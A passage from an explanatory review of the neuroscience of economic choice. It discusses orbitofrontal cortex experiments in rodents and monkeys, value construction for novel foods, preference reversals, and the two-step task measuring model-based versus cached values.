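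If the amounts are equal, a mouse usually takes the sugar water, but it will take plain water if there is enough of it. The indifference point, ρ, is the number of drops of water per drop of sugar water at which the mouse chooses each drink half the time. To find it, the researchers fit a curve to the choices. Let R be the number of drops of water on offer for each drop of sugar water:

chance of choosing water = 1 / (1 + e^(−X)), where X = η × ln(R / ρ)

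The steepness, η, measures how consistent the mouse is. In one session ρ was 2.2 and η was 2.1. With equal amounts, X is 2.1 × ln(1 / 2.2) = −1.66, so the mouse should choose water 16% of the time. This rises to 45% with twice as much water, 78% with four times as much and 89% with six times as much.

One drop of sugar water was worth 2.2 drops of water to this mouse. Three drops of sugar water were therefore worth 6.6 drops of water, so the mouse should slightly prefer them to six drops of water.

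The two numbers also help experimenters identify what goes wrong when they silence part of a mouse's brain. If the mouse could still compare amounts but no longer cared which drink it got, ρ would move to 1. If it chose more randomly, η would fall.

### Neurons that track value

In 2006 Padoa-Schioppa and Assad recorded neurons in the OFC of monkeys choosing between juices. They found three groups of neurons whose firing was related to the choice. Suppose a monkey values one drop of juice A as much as 2.2 drops of juice B and must choose between one drop of A and four of B. "Offer value" neurons for A fire in proportion to 2.2, and those for B in proportion to 4. The monkey takes B, so "chosen value" neurons fire in proportion to 4, and "chosen juice" neurons signal B.

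A decision needs the offer values as input, and the chosen juice is its result. Padoa-Schioppa therefore proposed that the OFC computes and compares the values of the goods at the moment of choice, before the brain plans a movement. Models built from these groups of neurons can make such choices. The neurons also respond to a given juice in the same way regardless of the alternative. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* notes that this helps explain why preferences are transitive, meaning that an animal that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

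In 2015 Padoa-Schioppa, who had studied the OFC through economic choice, and Schoenbaum, who had studied it through learning, published a dialogue on how their fields' ideas relate. They agreed that a "good" in economics corresponds roughly to an "outcome" in learning theory, and that the value behind an economic choice seemed to be of the same kind as the value that devaluation tests reveal, which the animal infers from a model. If so, silencing the OFC should disrupt both economic choice and the adjustment to devaluation.

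The recordings could not settle the matter, since the neurons might have been tracking values that the brain had stored long ago.

### Practised choices without the OFC

Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2017), working in Schoenbaum's laboratory, tested the prediction in *Lateral orbitofrontal inactivation dissociates devaluation-sensitive behavior and economic choice*. A hungry rat held its nose in a port between two small touchscreens, then touched the screen it preferred. Each screen showed a symbol whose shape indicated the flavour of the food pellets and whose segments indicated how many there were. Silencing the lateral OFC with light disrupted the rats' adjustment to devaluation but didn't change their economic choices.

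The researchers might have silenced the wrong part of the OFC, since brain scans in people tend to show value signals nearer the midline. Gardner, Conroy and colleagues therefore silenced the medial part in six rats (*Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, 2018). The average indifference point was 1.65 both with and without silencing, and the experiment could have detected a change of about a tenth. Silencing didn't make the rats' choices noisier either.

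The rats' preferences also stayed consistent across pairs of pellets. If one banana pellet is worth 1.5 grain pellets, and one grain pellet is worth 1.4 bacon pellets, a banana pellet should be worth about 2.1 bacon pellets. Their choices roughly fit this pattern whether or not the medial OFC was working.

Weak silencing seems unlikely to explain the result, because silencing the medial OFC in four of the same rats later made them give up sooner when each pellet required more and more lever presses.

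However, the rats had practised these choices for weeks. A referee whose comments appear with *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* suggested the decisions might have become relatively automatic. The rats might have learned a habitual response to each pair of symbols, or they might have been comparing two cached values. Either explanation would fit the view that the OFC is needed only for inference.

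### A meal before the choice

If practised choices were fully automatic, a meal should not change them. In *Real-Time Value Integration during Economic Choice Is Regulated by Orbitofrontal Cortex*, Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2019) measured rats' indifference points for pairs of pellet types. The next day the rats ate one of the two types freely, about 15 grams on average, and then chose between them again.

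In 19 of 24 control sessions, the meal shifted the rats' choices towards the pellet they already preferred. Rats moved away from the pellet they liked less after eating it in 10 of 11 sessions, and towards the one they liked more after eating it in 9 of 13, which the researchers call an appetizer effect. With the lateral OFC silenced during the choice, the shift was towards the preferred pellet in only 10 of 23 sessions, about what chance would produce.

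In the control sessions, the meal strengthened existing preferences. Chance errors in measuring the first day's preference would have made them look weaker, since an unusually high measurement tends to be followed by a lower one. But the meal may have worked by reducing hunger, as 15 grams of any food would, rather than by changing the value of one type of pellet. A less hungry rat may care less about getting more pellets and more about getting the flavour it likes, which would strengthen its preference whichever pellet it had eaten. Feeding the rats a third food before the test could show whether this is right. Either way, the rats took their current state into account, and the OFC was important for doing so.

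The rats received the pellets they chose, so they could have learned the new values during the test. The test had to include food because estimating an indifference point took many trials, and rats soon stop responding without food. However, the shift was already present in the first 20 trials and didn't grow afterwards. The light was also off while the rats ate.

In control sessions the indifference point moved by about 25%. A rat that had treated one banana pellet as equal to two grain pellets might now require 2.5 grain pellets. Gardner and colleagues suggest that the shift was limited because the choice depended partly on cached values and partly on current ones. This is plausible, but we can't infer how much each contributed from the size of the shift. If the meal had changed the pellets' relative worth by only 25%, a rat that computed its values from scratch would have shown the same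 shift.

When the OFC was silent, the indifference point moved from where it had been the day before about as much as in control sessions, but in no consistent direction. Cached values would have kept it in place, so falling back on them also doesn't quite describe what happened. Some of the movement may be measurement error, because each test used only a few of the usual offers.

### New amounts and new pairs

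*Processing in Lateral Orbitofrontal Cortex Is Required to Estimate Subjective Preference* (Gardner, Sanchez and colleagues, 2020) then directly tested whether practised choices were habits or comparisons of stored values.

In the first test, the researchers gave rats new combinations of amounts. A rat that had often chosen between one banana pellet and two grain pellets might now face a choice between three and six. If it had learned a separate response to each pair of symbols, it would have no response ready for this one. But the rats chose as consistently between new combinations as between familiar ones, even in the first four trials of each. Silencing the lateral OFC made no difference. Silencing the medial OFC may have made choices between new amounts slightly more erratic, but the evidence was weak (p = 0.061).

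This counts against the idea that the rats had learned a response to each pair of symbols, unless they treated new pairs like similar-looking old ones. It doesn't rule out cached values, because the rats had seen every symbol before and could have compared the stored values of the two in each pair.

For the second test, the researchers paired pellets that the rats knew well but had never had to choose between. If the rats stored a value for each symbol, a rat that stored 3 for a banana pellet and 2 for a chocolate pellet would have an indifference point of 1.5 from the first trial. The researchers compared the rats' choices on their first and second days with a new pair. For the first 44 trials, the indifference point and the steepness were further from their second-day levels than they were for familiar pairs (p = 0.003). After that, the difference disappeared.

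Silencing the lateral OFC made this early instability worse (p = 0.012), and the rats had not fully caught up by the end of the session. Silencing the medial OFC had no clear effect. After two more days of experience with the new pairs, silencing the lateral OFC in the same rats no longer had a detectable effect.

These results are hard for both sides to explain. If the OFC computes and compares the values behind every economic choice, rats should need it for familiar pairs as well as new ones. Economic theory also tends to assume that an animal already has preferences once it knows the goods, but these rats had to adjust theirs by trial and error. Learning theorists had explained why rats could do without the OFC by assuming that well-practised behaviour no longer uses a model. But the rats' choices didn't need the OFC, even though those choices didn't look like habits or like comparisons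 of one stored value per symbol.

Gardner and colleagues conclude that the rats used a model of the goods and their relative worth, and that the lateral OFC is needed only to extend or change that model. They point out that most evidence for the OFC's role in inference, including devaluation and sensory preconditioning, also involves something new. An established model might work without the OFC, but researchers rarely test this, because they usually show that an animal is using a model by putting the animal in a new situation.

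The argument against cached values is less secure than the argument against habits because it assumes that the brain stores the values of all the pellets on the same scale. The brain might instead store how good each pellet is compared with the pellets it usually appears beside. A grain pellet that mostly appeared beside worse pellets would then have a high stored value, and a chocolate pellet that mostly appeared beside better ones would have a low one. A rat choosing between the two for the first time would favour grain too much and have to correct itself, even though it had used only cached values.

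In that case, the lateral OFC might help rats learn the corrected values. *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice* (Miller, Botvinick and colleagues, 2022) supports a role in learning. But in the pellet experiment the light was on while the rats chose, not while they ate, so it would have had to disturb learning indirectly, for example by removing the expectation against which the rats compared their reward.

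### Mice and rats that do need the OFC

Other laboratories have found that silencing the OFC disrupts economic choice. Kuwabara and colleagues silenced it in seven mice. In every mouse, choices became noisier and the indifference point varied much more from session to session. Many fell back on simple patterns, such as favouring one side or repeating their last choice. In three control mice that lacked the light-sensitive protein, the same light had no clear effect.

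The mice relied on smell, and some of the virus that carried the protein had spread beyond the OFC, in some cases to areas that process smells. The choice deficit was larger in mice with more of the virus in the OFC, but not in mice with more of it in the olfactory bulb. This comparison included only five mice, though, so a disturbed sense of smell may still have contributed to the deficit.

Smell can't explain a similar result in rats that used pictures to choose between blackcurrant-flavoured and lemon-flavoured water (Gore, Hernandez and colleagues, 2023, *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making*). When the researchers silenced the OFC in 12 rats, the rats chose the larger reward less often, and their flavour preferences bore no relation to their usual ones. Silencing only the OFC's connections to the dorsomedial striatum also made rats worse at choosing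 the larger reward, but left their flavour preferences intact.

The rats still had some information about value. When a single picture appeared and only one response was available, they responded faster for larger rewards even with the OFC silenced. A cached value would be enough to produce this effect, so the result agrees with that of Jones and colleagues. But if the rats could read a cached value for each picture, it is unclear why they couldn't compare two of them.

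The OFC may be needed to compare the options, or to turn that comparison into a movement to the left or right. Gore and colleagues report that silencing also impaired choices between three drops and nothing, which hardly require the rat to weigh one good against another. In both mice and rats, many OFC neurons represented the value on offer on one side or the side the animal chose, whereas the monkeys' neurons represent juices rather than locations. The deficit in rodents may therefore be partly in deciding where to go for the reward, rather than in judging how much it is worth.

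### Stimulating the OFC in monkeys

In monkeys, the best evidence comes from adding activity instead of removing it. In *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices* (2020), Ballesta and colleagues passed electric current through the OFC while monkeys chose between two juices, and predicted which juice the monkeys would favour.

The prediction follows from how offer value neurons adapt to the range of values on offer. Suppose that during a session the value of juice A varies between 0 and 4 and that of juice B between 0 and 10. The neurons for each juice spread their firing over its whole range, so the same increase in firing represents a larger increase in value for B. If the current adds a tenth of the range to each, A gains 0.4 and B gains 1, and the monkey should choose B more often. The monkeys did shift towards the juice with the larger range, most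 clearly at a current of 50 microamperes. This shift is hard to explain as a general disturbance, which would not be expected to favour that juice.

In *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022) used much weaker currents of 5 to 15 microamperes and presented the two offers one after the other. Stimulation during the second offer, but not the first, made both monkeys' choices noisier without consistently favouring either juice. A monkey can compare the offers only once it has seen the second, so the researchers concluded that the OFC takes part in the comparison.

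The timing supports this conclusion, but the effect of current strength is puzzling. Stronger currents of 25 and 50 microamperes did not make choices noisier, while 125 microamperes did. Ballesta and colleagues suggest that very weak current mainly excites inhibitory neurons and so upsets a balance that the comparison depends on, but they haven't tested this yet.

Stimulation shows that activity in the OFC can influence a choice, but not that the animal needs the OFC to make one. Suppose the OFC and another region both estimate the value of each juice, and the monkey's choice depends on the average. Adding a false signal to the OFC would bias the choice, but the monkey could still use the other region's estimate to choose if the OFC were silenced. The stimulation results are therefore compatible with the findings in Schoenbaum's rats.

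Studies of people with brain damage come closer to testing whether a brain region is needed for choice. People with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex tend to have less consistent preferences. For example, they may prefer A to B and B to C, but choose C over A. This suggests that the region matters for choices between familiar goods. However, someone who knows apples, crisps and chocolate well may rarely have chosen between a particular two of them. Their choice might be more like a rat's first session with a new pair than its hundredth session with an old one.

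### Why the experiments disagree

A difference between species can't be the whole explanation, because silencing the OFC disrupted choices in one group of rats but not in another. The timing of the light also seems unlikely to be responsible, because in all the silencing experiments the light was on while the animal considered the offers.

Gore and colleagues showed their rats pairs of pictures only in test sessions, and suggest that rats in earlier studies had developed habits for particular pairs. But their test sessions could last 600 trials with only 15 combinations, so a rat might meet each combination about 40 times in a day. In the 2020 pellet experiment, rats met each offer only 16 times on the first day with a new pair, and stopped needing the lateral OFC a few days later. Unfamiliar combinations also can't easily explain why silencing impaired a choice between three drops and nothing,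 since Gore's rats had already been trained to go to the side with a picture.

The variety of the training is a more likely explanation. Schoenbaum's rats learned about six or eight flavours and chose between many pairs of them, whereas the mice and the other rats knew only two drinks. Gardner and colleagues suggest that animals trained on a single pair lack experience of comparing different goods. Wide experience might give a rat a model stable enough to use without the OFC. An experiment could test this by training some animals on one pair and others on many, with the same total number of trials, but none of these studies did so.

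The method of silencing may also explain the different results. Kuwabara and colleagues argue that the virus spreads less reliably in rats than in mice, and that halorhodopsin, the light-sensitive protein used in the 2017 experiment, often silences neurons less completely than their own method. They also point out that the 2017 rats did the devaluation task after the economic task, when the virus had had more time to work.

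The later experiments largely resolve the concern about time. In 2018 the researchers waited seven or eight weeks after injecting the virus before silencing the medial OFC, and they saw no sign that the effect grew over the next eight weeks. In 2020 silencing the lateral OFC disrupted rats' choices between new pairs, but it didn't disrupt the same rats' choices between those pairs a few days later. Since the virus was strong enough to disrupt the first choices, it can't have been too weak a few days later.

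But incomplete silencing could still explain the results. If some of the OFC's neurons kept working, they might be enough for an easy, familiar choice but not for a difficult new one. Gore's and Kuwabara's teams used proteins that may have silenced more of the region. Gore's team also targeted a somewhat different place, the ventrolateral part of the OFC. Schoenbaum's team silenced the lateral and medial parts in different rats, so the part left working in each rat may have compensated for the silenced one.

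The conflicting results could plausibly be due to either the variety of training or the strength of silencing. Using Gore and colleagues' method on rats that had been through the pellet training could help separate the two. If it disrupted their choices between familiar foods, the earlier null results would probably reflect incomplete silencing. If the rats still chose normally, variety of training would be the better explanation.

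### Value or a map of the task?

These disagreements are part of a larger dispute about what the OFC represents. The main alternative to the value theory is the cognitive map theory, in which the OFC represents the structure of the task: which situation the animal is in, what leads to what, and what the outcomes are like. If this theory is right, OFC neurons would often track value because value is one feature of the map.

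The map theory explains the results from rats better. It accounts for why the OFC matters even for pairs of neutral sounds, and why a meal or a new pair of pellets makes the lateral OFC necessary for a choice that otherwise doesn't depend on it. A value theorist could reply that Schoenbaum's team didn't fully silence the region, but that wouldn't explain the results with neutral sounds.

The results from monkeys favor the value theory, because the stimulation shifted choices as expected if it had increased the values of the juices. But a map could produce the same shift. Within a session, the value of an offer of juice A rises with the number of drops, so a neuron that seems to represent the value of A might instead represent the expected amount of A. In either case, increasing that signal would make the monkey choose A more often.

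Chosen value neurons are harder to explain in this way, because their firing follows the value of whichever juice the monkey takes. If one drop of A is worth 2.2 drops of B, these neurons respond about equally to one drop of A and to 2.2 drops of B, as a common scale requires. But their signal reflects the result of the choice, so it doesn't show that the monkey compared the offers on that scale beforehand. Some researchers doubt that the brain represents economic value at all.

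## Foods nobody has tasted: building a value from parts and memories

Someone offered tea jelly for the first time has no cached value for it. Unlike a rat choosing between familiar pellets in a new pairing, they also have no remembered taste to supply w(jelly) in the formula for inferred value. Their brain has to construct a value from something else, such as the jelly's ingredients or memories of similar foods.

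### Tea jelly and beetroot custard

In 2013 Barron, Dolan and Behrens made up 13 new foods by combining pairs of familiar ones, such as tea jelly, beetroot custard, and a raspberry and avocado smoothie. They showed the foods to 19 people without letting them taste or smell any, then scanned the participants' brains while they chose between the foods. Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, rose with the value of the chosen food.

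To see how people constructed these values, the team used repetition suppression, the tendency of a brain region to respond less when the same neurons have just been active. *Repetition suppression*, a review of the method, explains that the effect can show whether two different things share neurons. Suppose imagining tea jelly activates neurons for tea and neurons for jelly, and each set adds 10 units to a region's response. If recently active neurons respond 20% less, the total should be 18 just after the person has thought of tea, but 20 just after they have thought of avocado. If the brain represented tea jelly without using its ingredients, the response should be the same in both cases.

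The researchers picked two of the new foods for each participant, who tasted the four ingredients and learned which abstract shapes stood for which foods. In the scanner, participants saw the shapes and imagined the foods they stood for, so the suppression could not come from foods looking alike. Early in the session, the medial prefrontal cortex and the hippocampus both responded less to a new food after one of its own ingredients than after an ingredient of the other new food (p < 0.001 and p = 0.010, respectively).

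This comparison pools the two ingredients, so people might have thought of tea on some trials and jelly on others. A second comparison provides evidence that both memories were active together. Neurons that fire at the same time tend to form links, so if people recalled tea and jelly together when imagining tea jelly, the neurons representing the two should become linked. The medial prefrontal cortex did respond less to one ingredient after its partner than after an unrelated ingredient (p = 0.014), although the hippocampus did not. People who valued the new foods more showed more of this suppression (a correlation of about 0.5), but the suppression was unrelated to how much they valued the ingredients.

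Another 19 people learned the same names after tasting a small sample of each new food, and they showed less suppression. This counts against the simpler explanation that the suppression occurred because a name like "tea jelly" contains the names of both ingredients. The difference between the groups was clear in the hippocampus (p = 0.003). In the medial prefrontal cortex, it was borderline for the new foods (p = 0.053) and somewhat stronger for the link between ingredients (p = 0.033).

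In the first group, the suppression faded after the first third of the session, though they still hadn't tasted the foods. Barron and colleagues concluded that once people had imagined a food several times, they no longer needed to rebuild it from its ingredients. If so, the brain could construct a value at first and store it soon afterwards. This evidence concerns the idea of the food more than its value, because people on these trials were imagining foods, not judging their worth.

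### Adding up nutrients

The brain might also value a food by its attributes. Suzuki, Cross and O'Doherty (2017), in *Elucidating the underlying components of food valuation in the human orbitofrontal cortex*, scanned 23 people while they bid up to $3 for each of 56 foods. Afterwards, in a task the participants hadn't known about, they rated how much fat, sodium, carbohydrate, sugar, protein and vitamins each food contained. The researchers compared all 64 possible combinations of these ratings and found that four of them together predicted the bids best:

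value = constant + w₁ × fat + w₂ × carbohydrate + w₃ × protein + w₄ × vitamins

People's beliefs about nutrients predicted their bids better than the foods' actual contents did, and better than estimates of total calories.

Activity patterns in the lateral OFC carried information about all four nutrients and about value. The medial OFC carried information only about value, and its activity became more closely coupled with the nutrient areas while people considered a food. Suzuki and colleagues suggest that the lateral part represents the nutrients and the medial part combines them.

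This is plausible, but nearly all the foods were familiar, so nutrients would predict bids even if nobody used them to work out a value. If fatty foods have tasted good in the past, their stored values will be high and will correlate with fat. The activity patterns are better evidence, since most of the nutrient information remained after the researchers removed the effect of value. However, the primary visual cortex also contained information about all four nutrients, so finding such information in a region doesn't show that the brain uses it there to value food.

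Values built from attributes can be quite stable. *Preferences for nutrients and sensory food qualities identify biological sources* reports that monkeys' choices fitted consistent values for fat, sugar and texture across sessions and flavours, even though the cues for the foods changed daily. If the brain applies the same weights to the same attributes, it will compute the same value each time.

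Pessiglione and Daunizeau (2021), in *Bridging across functional models*, turn this idea into a general proposal about the OFC. Their network produces the values of the options, whereas most models of choice take those values as given and explain how the brain picks the larger one. One layer of simulated neurons represents an item's features, a second layer combines them, and a neuron outside the network reads the value as a weighted sum of the second layer's activity.

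The network can reproduce an odd pattern in recordings. The total activity of the human OFC tends to rise with value, but single neurons in monkeys are divided almost evenly between those that fire more for better options and those that fire less. In simulations with a realistic correlation between total activity and value, 50 to 66% of the neurons fired more for better options, compared with 54% in one set of monkey recordings. That range is wide enough that many other networks would fit it too. Damaging a version of the network that compares two options produced inconsistent preferences like those of patients with OFC damage.

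A network of this kind makes it harder to separate stored values from constructed ones. Suppose it has learned from past rewards that a unit of sugar is worth 2 and a unit of fat is worth 3. It will value a new dessert with two units of sugar and one of fat at 7. It has no stored value for the dessert, only for each attribute, and it could have learned those values from ordinary prediction errors. After a large meal it would still value the dessert at 7, unless the attribute values also depended on the state of the body.

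### Remembering past meals

People take longer to choose between two snacks when they like them about equally. They also take longer to judge which way a cloud of flickering dots is moving when the movement is weak, for a reason that is well understood. Each moment of watching gives a little unreliable evidence, and the brain adds it up until one answer is far enough ahead. But a picture of a chocolate bar doesn't provide more evidence the longer you look at it. If the brain just read out two stored values, it isn't obvious what evidence it would be adding up.

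Shadlen and Shohamy (2016), in *Decision Making and Sequential Sampling from Memory*, propose that the brain chooses between options by accumulating evidence from memories. Someone choosing between crisps and chocolate might recall when they last ate each one, think of the calories, or imagine eating them now. In a simplified version, each memory counts as one vote for one of the snacks, and the person decides when one snack is three votes ahead. If 70% of the memories favour chocolate, they will choose it 93% of the time, after 6.4 memories on average. If only 55% do, they will choose it 65% of the time and need 8.8 memories on average. Shadlen and Shohamy suggest that the brain has to use memories one at a time because the areas that add up evidence receive it through a narrow channel, though they describe the anatomy as speculative.

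A stored value could produce the same pattern of decision times if each reading of it were noisy and the brain combined several readings. Decision times therefore can't show that memories are involved.

Bakkour, Palombo and colleagues (2019), in *The hippocampus supports deliberation during value-based decisions*, looked for more direct evidence. They scanned 30 people who chose between pairs of familiar foods and, for comparison, judged whether a cloud of dots was mostly blue or mostly yellow. Activity in the hippocampus, which is important for memory, rose more steeply with decision time for the foods than for the dots. This held even after the researchers accounted for how close the foods were in value.

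Six people with amnesia, whose brain damage included the hippocampus and nearby areas, judged the dots about as quickly and accurately as 14 healthy people. But the patients took almost twice as long to choose between foods, and their choices agreed less well with their own earlier bids.

This result is surprising for familiar foods, because earlier work suggests that people can learn simple links between objects and rewards without the hippocampus. If the patients only had to look up two cached values, they should have chosen normally. The commentary *Remembering to choose the future* (Fellows, 2019) calls the result a strong case that the hippocampus takes part in deliberation about value.

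The role of the hippocampus is less certain. Bakkour and colleagues had reasoned beforehand that the patients might be faster if they deliberated less, or slower if they tried to deliberate and failed. They think the patients tried and failed, then fell back on a cruder sense of value. But either result would have fitted their hypothesis, so the slowness alone is not a strong test of it. Some of the inconsistency could also come from less reliable bids, which would match the patients' choices less well even if they chose normally, although this wouldn't explain the extra time. The experiment also can't distinguish remembering past meals from imagining future ones, which would be closer to inference. The patients' decision times also partly fitted a simple set of rules (quickly take a food you love, quickly reject one you hate, otherwise guess slowly), and some researchers see such rules as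 evidence that people can choose without values.

### Preferences that depend on the question

Psychologists had come to a similar idea decades earlier. They argued that people often have no ready-made preference and construct one when somebody asks. The best-known evidence comes from Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, who used pairs of bets like this one:

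- **Safer bet:** a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. On average it pays 0.99 × 4 − 0.01 × 1 = $3.95.
- **Riskier bet:** a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. On average it pays 0.33 × 16 − 0.67 × 2 = $3.94.

The researchers asked 173 students to choose between the bets in each pair, and later to name the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. The students chose the safer bet about half the time. But 127 of them then put a higher price on the riskier bet in every pair where they had chosen the safer one. The opposite reversal was rare. When 14 students played for real money, 32% of their responses were reversals of the expected kind and 5% were of the opposite kind. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same effect among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino.

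Their explanation is that people set a price by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it down too little. Suppose people adjust 80% of the way to the bet's average payout. The price then falls from $16 to $6.35 for the riskier bet, but only from $4 to $3.96 for the safer one. A choice between two bets has no such starting point.

Query theory, which Johnson, Häubl and Keinan proposed in 2007, is a later and more detailed account of this construction. It holds that people ask themselves a series of questions, and that answers to the first make answers to the next harder to recall. Someone selling a mug thinks first of reasons to keep it, while a buyer thinks first of reasons to keep the money, so sellers ask for more than buyers offer. When the researchers had people consider the reasons in the opposite order, the gap largely disappeared.

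In decision by sampling, a theory that Stewart, Chater and Brown published in 2006, the brain judges an amount without a stored scale of value. It compares the amount with a few others from memory or from the surroundings and counts how many are smaller. A $10 bottle of wine seems expensive to someone who remembers prices of $5, $6, $8 and $20, because three of the four are lower, but cheap to someone who remembers $8, $15, $20 and $30. People's apparent attitudes to money shift with the amounts they see in an experiment, as the theory predicts. However, Alempaki and colleagues (2019) found the same shift in data that they had altered so that the theory could no longer explain it.

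In 2003 Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec asked students whether they would buy various products at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked the most they would pay. Students whose digits were in the top fifth offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, and those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet nearly everyone offered more for the keyboard than for a trackball, and more for a good wine than for a lesser one. The researchers called this coherent arbitrariness, because the prices were arbitrary but their order made sense. The size of the effect is in doubt, since Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) found only very weak effects of this kind with ordinary goods.

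### Could a stored value explain these results?

People could give different answers even if their values were stored. The students in the keyboard experiment may have known quite well how much they wanted each product without knowing what that was worth in dollars. A random number could then have influenced the price they put on each product, while the stored values kept the products in a sensible order.

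Noise can produce apparent reversals too. O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, assume that each person has one stable preference, but that random errors affect both their choices and the prices they give. If the errors are as likely to go one way as the other, someone who prefers a bet should favour it at least half the time by either method. The percentages can differ, because one method may be noisier.

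The 173 students in the 1971 experiment chose the safer bet 51% of the time but priced it higher only 12% of the time. The results would look much the same if they all slightly preferred the riskier bet, named fairly precise prices, and chose almost at random. O'Donoghue and colleagues examined 323 earlier experiments and, even under their strictest assumptions about noise, could statistically reject stable preferences in only about 20% of them.

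They found more evidence against stable preferences in newer data that linked each person's choices to the prices that person set. They rejected stability in roughly 80% of 84 data sets, though people looked more cautious when choosing in about half of the sets and more cautious when pricing in the other half. This test also assumes that errors and differences between people follow a normal distribution, so some rejections may be due to that assumption.

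Other details of the original experiments are harder to explain as noise. Students who chose almost at random should have felt nearly indifferent, but they rated the strength of their preferences at about 3 on a scale from 1 to 4, and just as high for the preferences they later reversed. Lichtenstein interviewed one student who had chosen the safer bet three times out of three and priced the riskier one higher all three times. If he had one stable preference and made symmetric errors, the chance of this was at most one in eight, or one in four without the last round, when she reminded him of his earlier answers. Lichtenstein showed him that she could use his answers to take 149 points from him again and again, but he still said he would be happier playing the safer bet. His case is an illustration rather than a test, because she questioned him for having reversed his preference.

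The strongest evidence against the reply comes from the second experiment, in which 66 students judged 49 pairs of bets. The more the riskier bet could lose compared with the safer one, the more students chose the safer one (a correlation of 0.82), but the possible losses made no difference to which bet they priced higher. Possible winnings affected the prices (0.55) but not the choices (−0.03). Random errors in reading a single stored value can't produce this pattern. A bias could raise the price of bets with large prizes, but it would also have to cancel the effect of losses on prices without changing their effect on choices.

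So people weighed the parts of a bet differently depending on the question they were asked. But most of them had never seen these bets and had no stored values for them, so the reversals can't show whether people store values for foods they eat every week. A stable preference doesn't require a stored value either, because someone who works out the value the same way each time will also be consistent.

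A preference that changes with the question may still be built from stable parts. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) found that under certain conditions people seemed to add a bet's probability and its prize when they rated its attractiveness, but multiplied them when they set a price. Say a person scores one bet 0.9 for probability and 0.3 for its prize, and another 0.4 and 0.7. Adding the scores favours the first bet, 1.2 to 1.1, and multiplying them favours the second, 0.28 to 0.27. The preference reverses even though the person's scores stay the same.

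## The two-step game: measuring the mix of cached and inferred value

A devaluation test yields only a short stretch of useful behaviour, and it is a poor way to measure how much cached and inferred values each contribute to the same choice. In *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) designed a game in which the two kinds of value differ many times in a single session.

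Each round has two steps. The player first chooses between two symbols, A and B. A leads to a pink screen 70% of the time and a blue screen 30%, and B does the reverse. Each screen offers two more symbols, and the one the player picks either wins money or doesn't. The 70/30 odds never change, but each of the four second-step symbols has its own chance of winning, which drifts slowly and independently between 25% and 75%, so the player has to keep learning.

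### A win after a rare transition

Suppose A, B and all four second-step symbols have a stored value of 0.5. The player chooses A, lands on the blue screen (a rare transition), picks a symbol there and wins a reward of 1. With a learning rate of 0.2, that symbol's value rises to 0.6.

A player who relies on cached values also credits A, because choosing A came before the win. The value of A rises to 0.6 while the value of B stays at 0.5, so this player is more likely to choose A again.

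A player who uses a model works out what A and B are worth from the screens they lead to. The best symbol on the pink screen is worth 0.5 and the best on the blue screen is now worth 0.6:

inferred value of A = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53

inferred value of B = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57

The win made the blue screen more attractive, and B is the better way to get there, so this player is more likely to switch. If the win had followed the usual move from A to the pink screen, both players would have favoured A.

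Even the second player uses some stored values. Once a screen appears, neither player has anything left to plan, and both judge its symbols by estimates built up from past wins. The players differ only in how they value A and B.

### The hybrid formula

Daw, Gershman and colleagues assumed that people calculate both values for each first-step symbol and choose by a weighted average:

Q = w × Q(model-based) + (1 − w) × Q(model-free)

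The weight w is 1 for someone who only plans and 0 for someone who only uses cached values. In the example, with a w of 0.39, A is worth 0.573 and B 0.527, so the player still leans towards A. The player would lean towards B only if w were above about 0.71.

The model turns the difference into a probability with the same kind of curve that researchers fitted to the mice's choices between drinks:

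chance of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (Q(A) − Q(B))))

Here β, like the steepness of that curve, measures consistency. With β at 5, the chance of choosing A again after a win would be:

| Player | A led to pink (common) | A led to blue (rare) |
|---|---|---|
| Cached values only (w = 0) | 62% | 62% |
| Mixture (w = 0.39) | 59% | 56% |
| Planning only (w = 1) | 55% | 45% |

The differences on any one round are small, so people play many rounds. To estimate a person's w, researchers look for the combination of w, β, learning rates and a few other settings that makes the person's choices most probable.

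### Seventeen people in a scanner

In the original experiment, 17 adults each played 201 rounds while researchers scanned their brains. The players knew that each first-step symbol led mainly to one of the screens, but had to learn which one.

A win made people more likely to repeat their first choice (p < 0.00000001), as expected if they used cached values. But the effect of winning depended on whether the transition had been common or rare (p < 0.00005), which a purely cached value can't explain. The median w was 0.39, and the middle half of the group fell between 0.29 and 0.59. The formula treats each person's w as fixed throughout the game, so it doesn't explain how the brain sets the balance. One possibility is that the brain follows whichever value is more certain.

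In the scans, activity in the ventral striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens, reflected model-based prediction errors as well as cached-value ones. Theorists had expected it to reflect only errors in cached values. The researchers calculated the prediction error that a cached-value learner would make at each point, and how far a model-based error would differ from it. The difference explained activity that the cached-value error alone did not (p < 0.005 on the right side of the brain and p < 0.05 on the left), and the effect was larger in people with a higher w (a correlation of about 0.53).

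This fits the view that a model of the world supplies some of the values in dopamine's reward error. But the scans are much weaker evidence than the choices. Activity in the striatum also reflects signals from the cortex, so the model-based part may not come from dopamine. Activity at the start of each round showed an effect of the previous win, but on average no sign that this effect depended on the transition (p > 0.4). Other researchers have since argued that flaws in analyses of this kind probably produced spurious results. Using methods they consider more appropriate, they found no model-free prediction errors in the ventral striatum.

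Wunderlich, Smittenaar and Dolan (2012), in *Dopamine Enhances Model-Based over Model-Free Choice Behavior*, raised people's dopamine directly and found that their choices became more model-based. This is surprising if dopamine only updates cached values. However, the extra dopamine could have acted on frontal areas involved in planning as well as on the striatum.

### Learning and choosing in the rat OFC

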